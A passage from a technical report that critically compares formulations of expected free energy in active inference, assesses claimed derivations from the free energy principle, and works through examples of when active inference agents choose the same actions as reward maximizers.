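A designer may instead specify which states the agent prefers, p̃(s), and leave the observations to the model, so that p̃(o, s) = p(o|s) p̃(s). The formula then becomes

G(u) = KL[q(s|u) ‖ p̃(s)] + E_q[H[p(o|s)]].

This version closely parallels F, with risk replacing complexity and ambiguity replacing negative accuracy. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) uses this version. If the agent can see the state directly, ambiguity is zero and only risk remains.

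Millidge and colleagues call the version with preferred states mathematically equivalent to the one with preferred observations. Champion and colleagues show that this isn't true in general. They compare four formulations from the literature:

| Formulation | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic and epistemic value | −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[KL[q(s∣o, u) ‖ q(s∣u)]] |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | KL[q(o∣u) ‖ p̃(o)] + E_q[H[p(o∣s)]] |
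| Risk over states plus ambiguity | KL[q(s∣u) ‖ p̃(s)] + E_q[H[p(o∣s)]] |
| Entropy and expected energy | −H[q(s∣u)] − E_q[ln p̃(o, s)] |

The top two rows are always equal. The bottom two are equal if the preferences and the predictions use the same p(o|s), and in that case the top two cannot exceed them. The gap between the pairs is the expected KL divergence of the agent's post-observation belief from the belief its preferences would imply. It is large when the agent gets an observation it prefers from a state it does not prefer.

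The gap can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heater leaks carbon monoxide and the agent senses only whether the room is warm or cold. Its preferences give 80% to a warm room without gas, 18% to a cold room without gas, and 1% each to a warm and a cold room with gas. Its preferences over observations are then 81% for warm and 19% for cold. If the agent opens the window, the room will be cold and free of gas. If it leaves the window shut, the room will be warm and full of gas. Risk over states is −ln 0.18 = 1.71 for opening the window and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for leaving it shut, so an agent that minimizes this risk opens the window. Risk over observations is 1.66 for opening it and 0.21 for leaving it shut, so an agent that minimizes that risk instead leaves it shut.

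An agent that minimizes the risk over states, the larger quantity, may not minimize the risk over observations. In this example, the agent minimizes the risk over states by opening the window, but this gives it the higher risk over observations. Champion and colleagues suggest, however, that minimizing the larger quantity will also minimize the smaller one.

The two kinds of preference can also be incompatible. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, where the observation matches the state 60% of the time. Whatever the agent does, each observation occurs between 40% and 60% of the time. If a designer asks for 80% of one observation and 20% of the other, no distribution over states will produce this, and solving the equation gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. One can still compute the top two rows of the table with these preferences, but no preferences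 over states match them.

Champion and colleagues conclude that a designer must either choose preferences carefully enough to avoid such conflicts or give up the theoretical connection between the formulations. They add that the literature contains a justification only for the version with risk over states, but most programs and papers use the version with pragmatic and epistemic value.

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives the same inequality and then takes the expected value of the variational free energy without the usual approximations. The result is KL[q(s|u) ‖ p̃(s)] + H[q(o|u)], which no one in the field seems to use. This formula penalizes plans that lead to unpredictable observations, even informative ones, so an agent that minimized it would be reluctant to consult a sign that might point either way. "Minimizing expected free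 energy" can therefore mean quite different things, and a claim about what it leads an agent to do should specify the formula. Unless otherwise stated, the rest of this report uses the common formula, pragmatic plus epistemic value.

### How strong are the preferences?

To compare an active inference agent with a reward maximizer, one has to turn rewards into preferences. The usual way is

p̃(o) ∝ exp(λ R(o)),

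where R(o) is the reward that comes with observation o, and λ is the preference strength. When λ is zero, the agent prefers all observations equally. As λ grows, the distribution concentrates on the observations with the highest reward.

Taking logarithms, the pragmatic value is λ times the expected reward, minus a constant. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, divides through by λ and finds that the agent in effect maximizes

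expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain.

So λ determines how much reward an agent will give up for information. Learning the result of a fair coin toss has an epistemic value of ln 2 = 0.693. An agent with λ = 1 treats this as worth 0.69 of reward, and an agent with λ = 10 treats it as worth 0.07. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the units of reward. If a designer starts counting in cents instead of dollars, a reward maximizer will behave exactly as before, but an active inference agent with the same λ will give up only a hundredth as much money for the same information.

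Suppose an agent is choosing between the two feeding sites from the opening section and always sees where it is. With λ = 1, its preferences are the earlier 73% and 27%, so G is 0.31 for the better site and 1.31 for the worse one. If the agent picks plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it will go to the worse site 27% of the time, whereas if it always picks the plan with the lowest G, it will never go there.

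We can now add a path that forks unpredictably and leads to the better site 73% of the time. Its risk is zero because the predicted outcomes match the preferred ones exactly, so the agent prefers it to walking straight to the better site. In terms of pragmatic and epistemic value, the agent gives up some reward to find out where it will end up. A reward maximizer would never do this. With λ = 5, the preferences become 99.3% and 0.7%. The risk is then 0.01 for walking straight to the better site and 0.77 for taking the forking path, so both kinds of agent walk straight to the better site.

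### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

An agent's choice depends on how it plans as well as on its goal. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, distinguish open-loop planning, which scores fixed sequences of actions, from closed-loop planning, in which later actions can depend on what the agent has learned by then. They stress that this is different from whether the agent replans. An open-loop planner can replan after every real observation and still score each plan as if it could not change it later.

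Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent has two time steps. It can open a door immediately, or it can first read a sign that always shows which door has the prize and then open a door in the second step. Opening a door ends the game and gives a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't. Reading the sign subtracts 0.1 from the agent's total reward.

A reward maximizer that uses open-loop planning can consider "read, then open the left door" and "read, then open the right door". Each plan wins half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Opening a door at once has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent ignores the sign. A reward maximizer that uses closed-loop planning can also consider "read, then open whichever door the sign indicates". This plan always wins, for a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent reads the sign. Wei proves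 that closed-loop planning never has a lower expected reward than open-loop planning.

Most applications of active inference plan open-loop, according to Friston and colleagues. To score the plans in this game, add λ times the expected reward to the expected information gain, which gives −G apart from a constant that is the same for both plans. Higher is better:

Open at once: 0.5λ + 0.693

Read, then open: 0.4λ + 1.386

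When the agent opens a door, it learns where the prize is. This information is worth ln 2 = 0.693, even though the game is over and the agent can no longer use it. Reading the sign is worth another 0.693 but carries a penalty of 0.1λ, so the agent reads it only when λ is below 6.93.

| λ | Open at once | Read, then open | What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.193 | 1.786 | Reads the sign | 0.9 |
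| 5 | 3.193 | 3.386 | Reads the sign | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.693 | 5.386 | Opens a door | 0.5 |

After reading the sign, the agent updates its belief and plans again, so it opens the right door and gets 0.9, although it predicted only 0.4 when it first planned. As λ increases, the information bonus matters less and the agent becomes an open-loop reward maximizer, so the agent with the strongest preference for the prize does worst.

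The score of 1.386 also overstates how much the agent can learn. There are only two possibilities, so it cannot learn more than 0.693 in the whole game. Once it has read the sign, it will learn nothing new by opening the door. The double counting comes from the open-loop belief. In Wei's statement of the standard formula, the agent predicts the state at each step without accounting for what it will have observed earlier. When it scores the second step, it still considers the prize equally likely to be behind either door, so it expects to learn the same fact again.

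If the agent counted the information only once, reading and then opening would score 0.4λ + 0.693, and it would open a door immediately for every positive λ. It reads the sign only because it overestimates the information, which happens to offset its underestimate of the reward. An agent using sophisticated inference, the recursive version of the theory, makes neither mistake and reads the sign at any positive λ.

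Friston and colleagues use a similar game to argue for active inference. The player can pull a left, right or middle arm. One outer arm increases the player's winnings and the other decreases them, and a player who has pulled one cannot switch to the other. The middle arm doesn't affect the winnings but reveals which outer arm pays. They say the game confounds agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only of sequences fixed in advance. A closed-loop reward maximizer will pull the middle arm and then the arm that pays, so the game confounds only reward maximizers that plan open-loop.

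In the two-door game, replanning is enough for the agent to choose well once it has read the sign. Nuijten and de Vries built a maze where replanning is often not enough. The maze has five positions in a ring, two of which could be the goal. Visiting a cue reveals which one is the goal, but the agent then lands on a random position in the ring. A dial controls how reliably the agent can move. On the highest setting its moves always work, and on lower settings they may send it to a safe exit, where it has to stay. At the highest setting, the reward is 1 for ending at the goal, −1 for ending elsewhere on the ring, and 0.33 for ending at the exit. Each program ran for 100 episodes, looking three steps ahead and replanning after each real step.

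Standard open-loop planning with expected free energy visited the cue in 55% of episodes and reached the goal in 12%. Its average reward was 0.065, much less than it would have earned by going to the exit every time. Sophisticated inference always visited the cue, reached the goal in 95% of episodes, and averaged 0.927. Nuijten and de Vries also tested a program that minimized variational free energy with added terms for seeking information, and it reached the goal in 98% of episodes. When they kept these terms and made its planned actions independent of future states, it still visited the cue in every episode but reached the goal in only 1%, because it could not plan to act on the information it gained.

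Nuijten and de Vries also conclude that the agent needs an epistemic term, because the same program without one never visited the cue and reached the goal only 44% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the program's planned later actions could depend on which position was the goal, apparently whether or not the plan included a visit to the cue. A program that plans this way gains nothing by visiting the cue. A reward maximizer whose planned actions could depend only on what it would have observed by then would visit the cue, since a reward of 1 is better than the 0.33 it can get without knowing the goal.

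## Does expected free energy follow from the free energy principle?

Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for novelty or information to an agent's reward to make it explore. Advocates of active inference say their agents don't need one, because the quantity they minimize, expected free energy, already includes curiosity. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the theory's main uses for reinforcement learning. If expected free energy follows from the free energy principle, then anything that persists should seek information. Otherwise, epistemic value is another bonus that somebody chose to add, and the case for it rests on how well it works.

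The usual argument is by contradiction. According to the principle, everything about an agent, including whatever determines its plans, changes to lower its free energy. An agent that expected to choose plans with high free energy would contradict the principle, so an agent must expect to choose plans with low free energy. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument needs a definition of free energy for future observations, and that most of the literature assumed expected free energy was the right one.

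### Extending free energy into the future

Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it is never lower than the surprisal. Millidge and colleagues ask for an extension that keeps both properties. They propose the free energy of the future:

FEF(u) = E_q[ln q(s|o, u) − ln p̃(o, s)]

It differs from the expected free energy G(u) only in its first term, which contains the belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

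FEF(u) − G(u) = E_q[ln q(s|o, u) − ln q(s|u)].

The right-hand side is the expected information gain, so

G(u) = FEF(u) − expected information gain.

On this account, expected free energy contains a reward for information because its definition subtracts one. Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. If p̃(o, s) is split into p̃(o|s) and q(s|u), then

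FEF(u) = −E_q[ln p̃(o|s)] + expected information gain,

and the agent treats learning as a cost. The penalty is the complexity term of ordinary variational free energy, and in planning it makes the agent avoid observations that would change its mind.

Whether an agent that minimizes FEF avoids information depends on how the designer states the preferences. If the preferences are over observations and inference is exact, then p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) q(s|o, u), the terms for the states cancel, and FEF(u) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)]. The agent then maximizes pragmatic value and is indifferent to information. If the preferences are over states, then FEF(u) = KL[q(s|u) ‖ p̃(s)] + H[q(o|u)], the formula Kenny derived, and the agent avoids information.

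To see the difference, suppose that a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent has a moment to look at something. It can look at a sign that shows where the prize is, a blank wall, or a screen that shows one of two patterns at random. It has no preference among the five possible observations or, where preferences concern states, among the six combinations of where it looks and where the prize is. Lower scores are better:

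| Quantity to minimize | Sign | Blank wall | Random screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, preferred observations | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Free energy of the future, preferred observations | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Free energy of the future, preferred states | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Free energy of the expected future, preferred observations | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

The agent in the third row stares at the wall, which is roughly the dark room problem again. So the natural extension discourages exploration for some ways of stating preferences. It does not encourage exploration for either of the ways shown here, and this weaker claim is enough to undermine the usual argument.

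With exact inference, expected free energy is also a lower bound on the expected surprisal of outcomes, not an upper bound, because it equals that surprisal minus the information gain. An agent can therefore lower it by learning more while its outcomes become more surprising. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* presents minimizing expected free energy as a way of "avoiding surprise on average", but the forking path in the previous section is a counterexample. With λ = 1, the agent prefers the forking path to the direct path, even though the expected surprisal under its preferences is 0.58 on the forking path and 0.31 on the direct path.

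Millidge and colleagues also examine earlier attempts at a derivation. Two of them work only if an observation leaves the agent's belief unchanged, which makes the information gain they were supposed to explain zero. One could reply that the gap closes in the long run, since an agent that has learned everything has no more information to gain. Millidge and colleagues accept this as practical reasoning, but note that it is also the standard reason for adding exploration bonuses by hand, because exploring can be worse in the short term but helps later.

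Their own alternative, the free energy of the expected future, starts from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants:

FEEF(u) = KL[q(o, s|u) ‖ p̃(o, s)]

This quantity contains the same information gain as expected free energy. It becomes the variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent can use it for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest that it may be a better candidate than expected free energy for what the free energy principle requires.

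It handles noise poorly. It equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, so the agent no longer avoids unpredictable observations, and in the table it rates the random screen as highly as the sign. Millidge and colleagues describe the extra term as a further incentive to explore, but the agent can't learn anything from the screen. Starting from a divergence between predicted and preferred futures is also a choice, although an intuitive one.

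Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy in practice, and they accept that a derivation might exist in continuous time. They also suspect that a proper account of exploration has to link time steps, so that an agent can value information now for the reward it will bring later.

### A derivation from physics

Da Costa and colleagues derive expected free energy without extending variational free energy at all. They describe an agent and its environment as one random process. Let s be the path the environment takes through time, o the agent's observations, a its future actions, and h its history so far. The rules of probability give

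−ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(o|s, a, h) + ln P(s|a, h) − ln P(a|s, o, h) − ln P(s, o|h)],

where the average runs over the paths and observations that are possible given a and h.

They then assume a "precise agent", one whose observations and actions are completely determined by the environment's path. Given s, the actual observations and actions have probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so two of the terms vanish:

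−ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(s|a, h) − ln P(s, o|h)]

Da Costa and colleagues call P(s, o|h) the agent's preferences. The right-hand side then has the form of expected free energy, and the agent is most likely to take the actions that score lowest on it. Friston and colleagues similarly claim in their 2022 paper on the free energy principle that expected free energy identifies the most likely path of an agent's actions.

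The precise-agent assumption is strong. Da Costa and colleagues defend it on the grounds that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, and that some description of the environment is detailed enough to determine what they do. But in classical mechanics a person's movements also depend on the state of their own brain. The assumption is easier to accept because s includes the environment's future, where actions leave traces. Someone who knew every footprint could work out where a person had walked. This is a much weaker sense of "determine" than the word suggests, and it requires an extremely detailed description. For the medical test, s would have to include whatever caused each false positive.

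The assumption also removes ambiguity, the part of the formula that was supposed to explain curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues split their result into risk and ambiguity, where ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that remains once the environment's path is known. If the path fixes the observations, ambiguity is zero for every action. Only risk is left, and for a precise agent the risk of an action is −ln P(a|h), the quantity the derivation began with.

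If a man walks past an informative sign 99% of the time, the expected free energy of walking past is −ln 0.99 = 0.01, and that of reading the sign is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. He therefore "minimizes expected free energy" by ignoring the sign, because his "preferences" are defined by what tends to happen, including his own habits. Da Costa and colleagues present this generality as a strength, saying that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. But because the result also covers incurious agents, it cannot show that agents must be curious.

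An active inference program normally uses a coarser model with noisy observations, and a designer chooses its preferences. Its ambiguity term can affect what it does, but the proof does not apply to such a program. The proof also does not support the common formula, pragmatic plus epistemic value, which gives only a lower bound on the quantity that Da Costa and colleagues derived.

### Adding the missing terms

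Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, take a more direct approach. They start with the variational free energy F of a model that includes preferences about the future, and work out what one has to add to it to get planning with expected free energy. With θ for the unknown parameters of the model, such as the layout of a maze, the additions at each time step t are

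H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})] − H[q(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)] + 2H[q(o_t|s_t, θ)] − H[q(o_t|s_t)].

The term H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})] is the planning correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced in 2024. Without it, an agent that minimizes F can settle on beliefs that assume good luck no policy could bring about. The correction penalizes uncertainty about which action the agent will take in each state, so that the policy achieves its predicted score. Nuijten and colleagues describe planning with this correction alone as maximizing expected reward. Their appendix gives the exact quantity as the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which equals expected reward only when outcomes are certain. An even chance of a reward of 0 or 2 scores 1.43 on this measure, while a certain reward of 1 scores 1, so the agent is somewhat too willing to take risks.

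The term −H[q(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)] favors actions that could lead to many different states. Adding it makes the agent minimize risk.

One copy of H[q(o_t|s_t, θ)] penalizes ambiguity. The other copy, added to −H[q(o_t|s_t)], equals minus the expected information gain about θ, so together they reward novelty.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* had already obtained all the terms above except the planning correction by multiplying the agent's model by extra factors called epistemic priors, which the agent computes from its current beliefs. The factor for novelty, for example, is exp(KL[q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), which makes an observation more probable in the model the more the agent would learn about θ from it. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model is exactly F plus the terms above, except the planning correction.

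One can therefore call planning with expected free energy a kind of variational inference, but the same method works for almost any objective. To make an agent minimize F plus the average of some cost c, one multiplies its model by exp(−c). Reversing the sign in the novelty factor gives an agent that avoids learning, and that agent can equally be described as minimizing variational free energy.

Choosing the corrections therefore amounts to choosing the objective. Nuijten and colleagues come close to saying this. They list a designer's three choices, one of which is "the entropy correction selecting the objective", and attribute everything specific to active inference to that choice. The corrections would still be a choice even if, as a defender could argue, epistemic priors encode which quantities an agent controls, infers and observes, and these roles are not arbitrary. Nuijten and colleagues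 count the assignment of roles as a separate choice, so the roles do not settle which corrections to add.

Their result is more useful for engineering, because it lets one algorithm run with different terms switched on. They tested five versions for 1,000 episodes each in three grid worlds whose layout the agent did not know:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid with two hidden holes, and slips 10% of the time. Its sensors are noisy, but a scan makes all its later readings of the grid almost perfectly reliable.
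- In RockSample, three rocks on a 4×4 grid may each be good or bad. Collecting a good rock earns 2, collecting a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. Checking a rock gives one reading, which is always right at the rock itself and right 75% of the time from two squares away.
- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold on a 5×5 grid with four pits and a monster. It senses nearby dangers but not their exact positions, and a scan sharpens its senses for only one step.

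| Terms added to F | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and risk term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, scanning makes every later observation less ambiguous, so the earlier method favors scanning even without a novelty term. In the other two worlds, the only benefit of a check or scan is what its single reading reveals about the layout, and the version with all the terms does much better than the rest. In RockSample, that version retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while every other version went straight to the exit.

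These large differences don't show that reward maximization fails in these worlds. The Bayes-optimal policy would walk to each rock, check it there, and collect only the good ones. With 1.5 good rocks on average, it would earn about 4, the same as the version with all the terms. Nuijten and colleagues say that checking has no value without the novelty term and that leaving is optimal, because an unchecked rock is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. That is true only of an agent that plans as if it could not use what the check reveals. In these programs, planned actions depend on the agent's position, but beliefs about the rocks stay fixed during planning.

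The tests also leave open whether the information terms need the planning correction, since no version includes those terms without it. The designers still had to decide how much to discourage scanning. Before planning, they made a scan a tenth as probable as a move in Frozen Lake and seven tenths as probable in Wumpus World.

### Doubts about the principle itself

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found errors in Friston's original argument for the free energy principle itself, which holds that the inside of a persisting thing appears to infer what is outside it.

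The Markov blanket is the boundary between a system's inside and its outside. Some papers define it by which parts influence which, and others by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues construct small systems that satisfy one definition but not the other, so a proof that assumes one does not automatically hold under the other. A later version of the argument for the free energy principle combines the influence condition with further restrictions. Biehl and colleagues show that under this combination the inside no longer responds directly to the sensory part of the boundary, which makes it odd to call that part sensory.

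Biehl and colleagues' most damaging objection concerns the step from physics to belief. Friston argued that because the divergence between the belief encoded by the internal states and the correct belief does not change as the internal states change, it must be at its minimum, where the two beliefs are equal. This doesn't follow, because the divergence could also stay constant at a higher value, such as 5. Biehl and colleagues give an example in which the encoded belief satisfies all the conditions but can be arbitrarily far from the correct one.

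Later versions avoid this counterexample by changing what counts as the belief. In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues define it as the exact conditional distribution, so it cannot be wrong. Other papers attach the belief to the most likely internal state for a given state of the boundary. Biehl and colleagues accept that their proof does not apply to that version, but call it a different proposal. They add that such a belief depends only on the boundary, so it is unclear why one should attribute it to the internal states.

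In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine how often the principle's conditions hold. They study linear systems with random noise and weakly coupled parts, which are about the simplest systems that could meet the conditions. Even in these systems, the conditions hold only for a narrow range of parameters. The conditions also require a symmetry between perception and action that Aguilera and colleagues consider very unusual in living things.

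They also object that the argument confuses how a system changes on average with how its average state changes. A swinging pendulum, for example, passes through the bottom of its arc equally often in each direction, so its average velocity there is zero, but it is never at rest there. Predicting where it will go next requires knowing where it came from. The principle similarly averages over every history that could have led to the current state of the boundary, so it is little help in predicting what any one of these systems will do.

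Defenders of the principle concede part of this. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) agrees that the earlier equations were ambiguous, but argues that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) calls the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle. It accepts that the principle is unsuitable for certain simple systems when stated in terms of states, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths would apply much more widely.

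A version of the principle based on paths would be closer to the derivation by Da Costa and colleagues, but it would need a further assumption to rule out the man who ignores signs. Engineers can do without that assumption because they can start by assuming an agent that minimizes expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms do not affect such work.

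## When do the two theories choose the same actions?

An engineer who wants to maximize a reward can build an active inference agent by translating the reward into preferences. Whether this agent acts like a reward maximizer depends on how strong its preferences are and how it plans. The comparison is simplest when the agent can see the state of the world, because it has nothing to infer and no observation is ambiguous.

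### Translating between rewards and preferences

Taking the logarithm of the usual translation, p̃(s) ∝ exp(λR(s)), turns preferences back into rewards:

R(s) = (1/λ) ln p̃(s) + constant

The constant is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect any choice. Suppose a designer expresses a preference for warmth by assigning a probability of 70% to a warm room, 20% to a mild one and 10% to a cold one. With λ = 1, the corresponding rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and exponentiating them gives back 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

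Any preference distribution that gives every outcome some probability is a Boltzmann distribution, one proportional to exponentiated reward, if its logarithm is taken as the reward. For these distributions, *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) is therefore wrong to argue that preference distributions are more flexible than rewards because reinforcement learning implicitly assumes a Boltzmann distribution while active inference can use any distribution. (The paper prints a minus sign before the reward, which would make the agent prefer low rewards, but the argument needs a plus.)

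A preference distribution that gives an outcome zero probability cannot be converted into a reward, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a reward has to be finite. Such a distribution is also a problem within active inference. Any plan that could lead to that outcome has infinite expected free energy, so the agent cannot rank its plans if every plan could lead to it. Some rewards also have no corresponding preference distribution. For example, if an agent earns 1 for each coin it collects, with no upper limit, then exp(λ × number of coins) grows without bound and no scaling will make the values sum to one.

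The translation also shows where the two theories part. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, rewrite expected reward as a constant minus a cross-entropy, which here is the average surprisal of the agent's outcomes under its preferences. With Z for the sum of exp(λR) over all states,

λ × expected reward = ln Z − average surprisal.

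For the two feeding sites with rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, ln Z is 1.31, so going to the better site has an average surprisal of 0.31. A reward maximizer makes this average as small as possible. An active inference agent that sees the state minimizes

G(u) = KL[q(s|u) ‖ p̃(s)] = average surprisal − H[q(s|u)],

so it also gets credit for the entropy of its future states. In a visible world, this entropy is the only difference between the two objectives.

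### Strong preferences and fixed plans

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and three co-authors work out when the two theories choose the same actions. They assume a finite number of states, actions and time steps, and an agent that knows the transition probabilities and adds up its rewards without discounting. Rewards depend only on the current state, which excludes nothing because a designer can define that state to include the previous state and action. They call a policy Bellman-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time.

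Substituting the translation into G gives

G(u) = −λ × expected reward − H[q(s|u)] + constant,

where s now stands for the whole sequence of future states. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, while the reward term grows with λ. As λ goes to infinity, the plans with the lowest G are therefore always among those with the highest expected reward.

In any particular problem, a finite λ is enough to make the two theories choose the same actions. The forking path, which leads to the better feeding site 73% of the time, has an entropy of 0.58 and an expected reward 0.27 lower than that of the direct path. An active inference agent therefore takes the direct path once λ exceeds 0.58/0.27, or about 2.2.

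The theorems hold if one first finds the agent's choice at each finite λ and only then lets λ grow. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues sometimes describe the limit differently, as an agent whose preferences put all their probability on the states with the highest reward. Such an agent would give every other state zero probability. If no plan were certain to reach the best states, every plan would then have infinite G, and the agent could not tell a plan that earns 0.6 from one that earns nothing.

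The first theorem concerns the standard scheme, in which the agent weights each plan by exp(−G), adds up the weights of all plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. If the agent looks only one step ahead, each action is a plan by itself, and as λ goes to infinity the agent picks an action with the highest expected reward. The scheme is therefore Bellman-optimal for a horizon of one step, but generally not for longer ones.

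A small example shows why. An agent takes action A or B, sees where it has arrived, and then moves left or right. Action A leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Moving left earns 1 in the first room, moving right earns 1 in the second, and the wrong move earns nothing. Action B leads to a corridor where either move earns 0.6.

The plans "A, then left" and "A, then right" each succeed in only one of the rooms, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. Both plans that start with B earn 0.6, so an agent that compares fixed plans by their expected reward chooses B. But a policy that chooses A, then moves left in the first room and right in the second, earns 1 every time.

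Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues say the standard scheme fails because it counts courses of action that the agent would not later follow. That is correct, but when λ is very large, the best plan has far more weight than the others, so adding up the weights does little harm. The agent still fails because none of its plans can respond to what it sees. This happens only when actions have uncertain outcomes. If the agent knew exactly where each action would lead, some fixed plan would earn as much as the best policy, and the standard scheme would be optimal over any finite horizon as λ went to infinity.

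In this example, the standard scheme chooses A when λ is below 6.93, but for a bad reason. It adds the entropy of the random choice between rooms, 0.693, to A's score. Leaving out constants, −G is 0.5λ + 0.693 for A and 0.6λ for B. After choosing A, the agent sees the room, plans again and gets a reward of 1. But A would have scored the same if both rooms had given a reward of 0.5 for any move, and the agent would then have given up 0.1 of reward to enter a random room. Programs that add up a separate divergence for each time step, a common shortcut, count the entropy twice in the original example and choose A until λ reaches 13.9.

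### Sophisticated inference

The standard way to find a Bellman-optimal policy is backward induction. One first works out the best action in every state at the last decision, then uses those answers to find the best actions at the decision before it, and so on back to the present. Sophisticated inference applies the same idea to expected free energy. At the last decision, the score of an action is

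G(a|s) = KL[q(s′|s, a) ‖ p̃(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. At every earlier decision, it is

G(a|s) = KL[q(s′|s, a) ‖ p̃(s′)] + E[G(a′|s′)],

where a′ is an action with the lowest G in the state s′ that the agent reaches. The agent thus scores an action on the assumption that it will choose well afterward, whatever happens.

In the example, the agent starts with the second move. It finds that left is best in the first room and right in the second, and that either move is equally good in the corridor. It then scores A using the best move in each room. Leaving out constants again, −G is now λ + 0.693 for A and 0.6λ for B:

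| λ | A, fixed plans | A, sophisticated inference | B, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.193 | 1.693 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.193 | 5.693 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.693 | 10.693 | 6.0 |

Higher scores are better, so the sophisticated agent chooses A however strong its preferences are. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to infinity, sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction and is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon. The proof works backward from the last step, so it does not cover problems that have no last step.

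*Prior preferences in active inference agents* summarizes the theorem as showing that minimizing expected free energy implies reward maximization when planning is sophisticated, but this omits the condition on λ. In the version where both rooms always give a reward of 0.5, a sophisticated agent also prefers A to the reward of 0.6 in the corridor until λ exceeds 6.93.

At finite λ, though, the recursion is still a Bellman equation for a slightly different reward. The negative of the KL term is λ times the expected reward of the next state, plus the entropy of that state, minus a constant. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, this entropy depends only on the current state and action, so it can be counted as part of the reward. A sophisticated agent that can observe the state therefore maximizes a reward that includes a bonus for unpredictable transitions. Milosevic and colleagues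 instead use the entropy of the state at each time across all the paths the policy could have taken to reach it. That entropy depends on the whole policy, and their version of expected free energy has no ordinary value function.

### Ties between actions

When several actions share the highest expected reward, a reward maximizer can pick any of them, but an active inference agent picks those with the highest entropy of future states, however large λ becomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues describe this as keeping the agent's options open, since it commits the agent least to a particular sequence of states.

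"Keeping options open" is a generous description of maximizing this entropy, which is calculated with the agent's actions already given and so comes entirely from chance. If ten doors each lead to a different known place, choosing one adds no entropy, so a hall with ten such doors scores no better than a hall with one. If the rewards are equal, a trapdoor that drops the agent in a random place scores higher than either hall, although most people would say that the hall with ten doors leaves more options open.

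### Hidden states and unknown worlds

The results also hold in worlds with hidden states if the agent's beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. The ambiguity term doesn't grow with λ, so it also ends up mattering only in ties, where the agent prefers plans that will give unambiguous observations. In the limit, the standard scheme maximizes reward one step ahead, and sophisticated inference does so over any finite horizon.

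Actual programs usually don't meet these conditions. In sophisticated inference, Friston and colleagues keep the search manageable by ignoring future outcomes and actions whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. This can make an agent overlook rare disasters. For example, a 5% chance of losing 100 lowers the expected reward by 5, but an agent with a 1/16 threshold would ignore it.

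An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can treat them as additional hidden quantities and plan how its beliefs about them will change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. Friston and colleagues say that sophisticated inference, the strongest version of active inference, recovers it as λ goes to infinity. With very strong preferences, the agent therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy that reinforcement learning had already defined. *Distributional Active Inference* describes later work by Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2024), who derived similar recursions over beliefs and used them to train programs with a standard reinforcement learning method.

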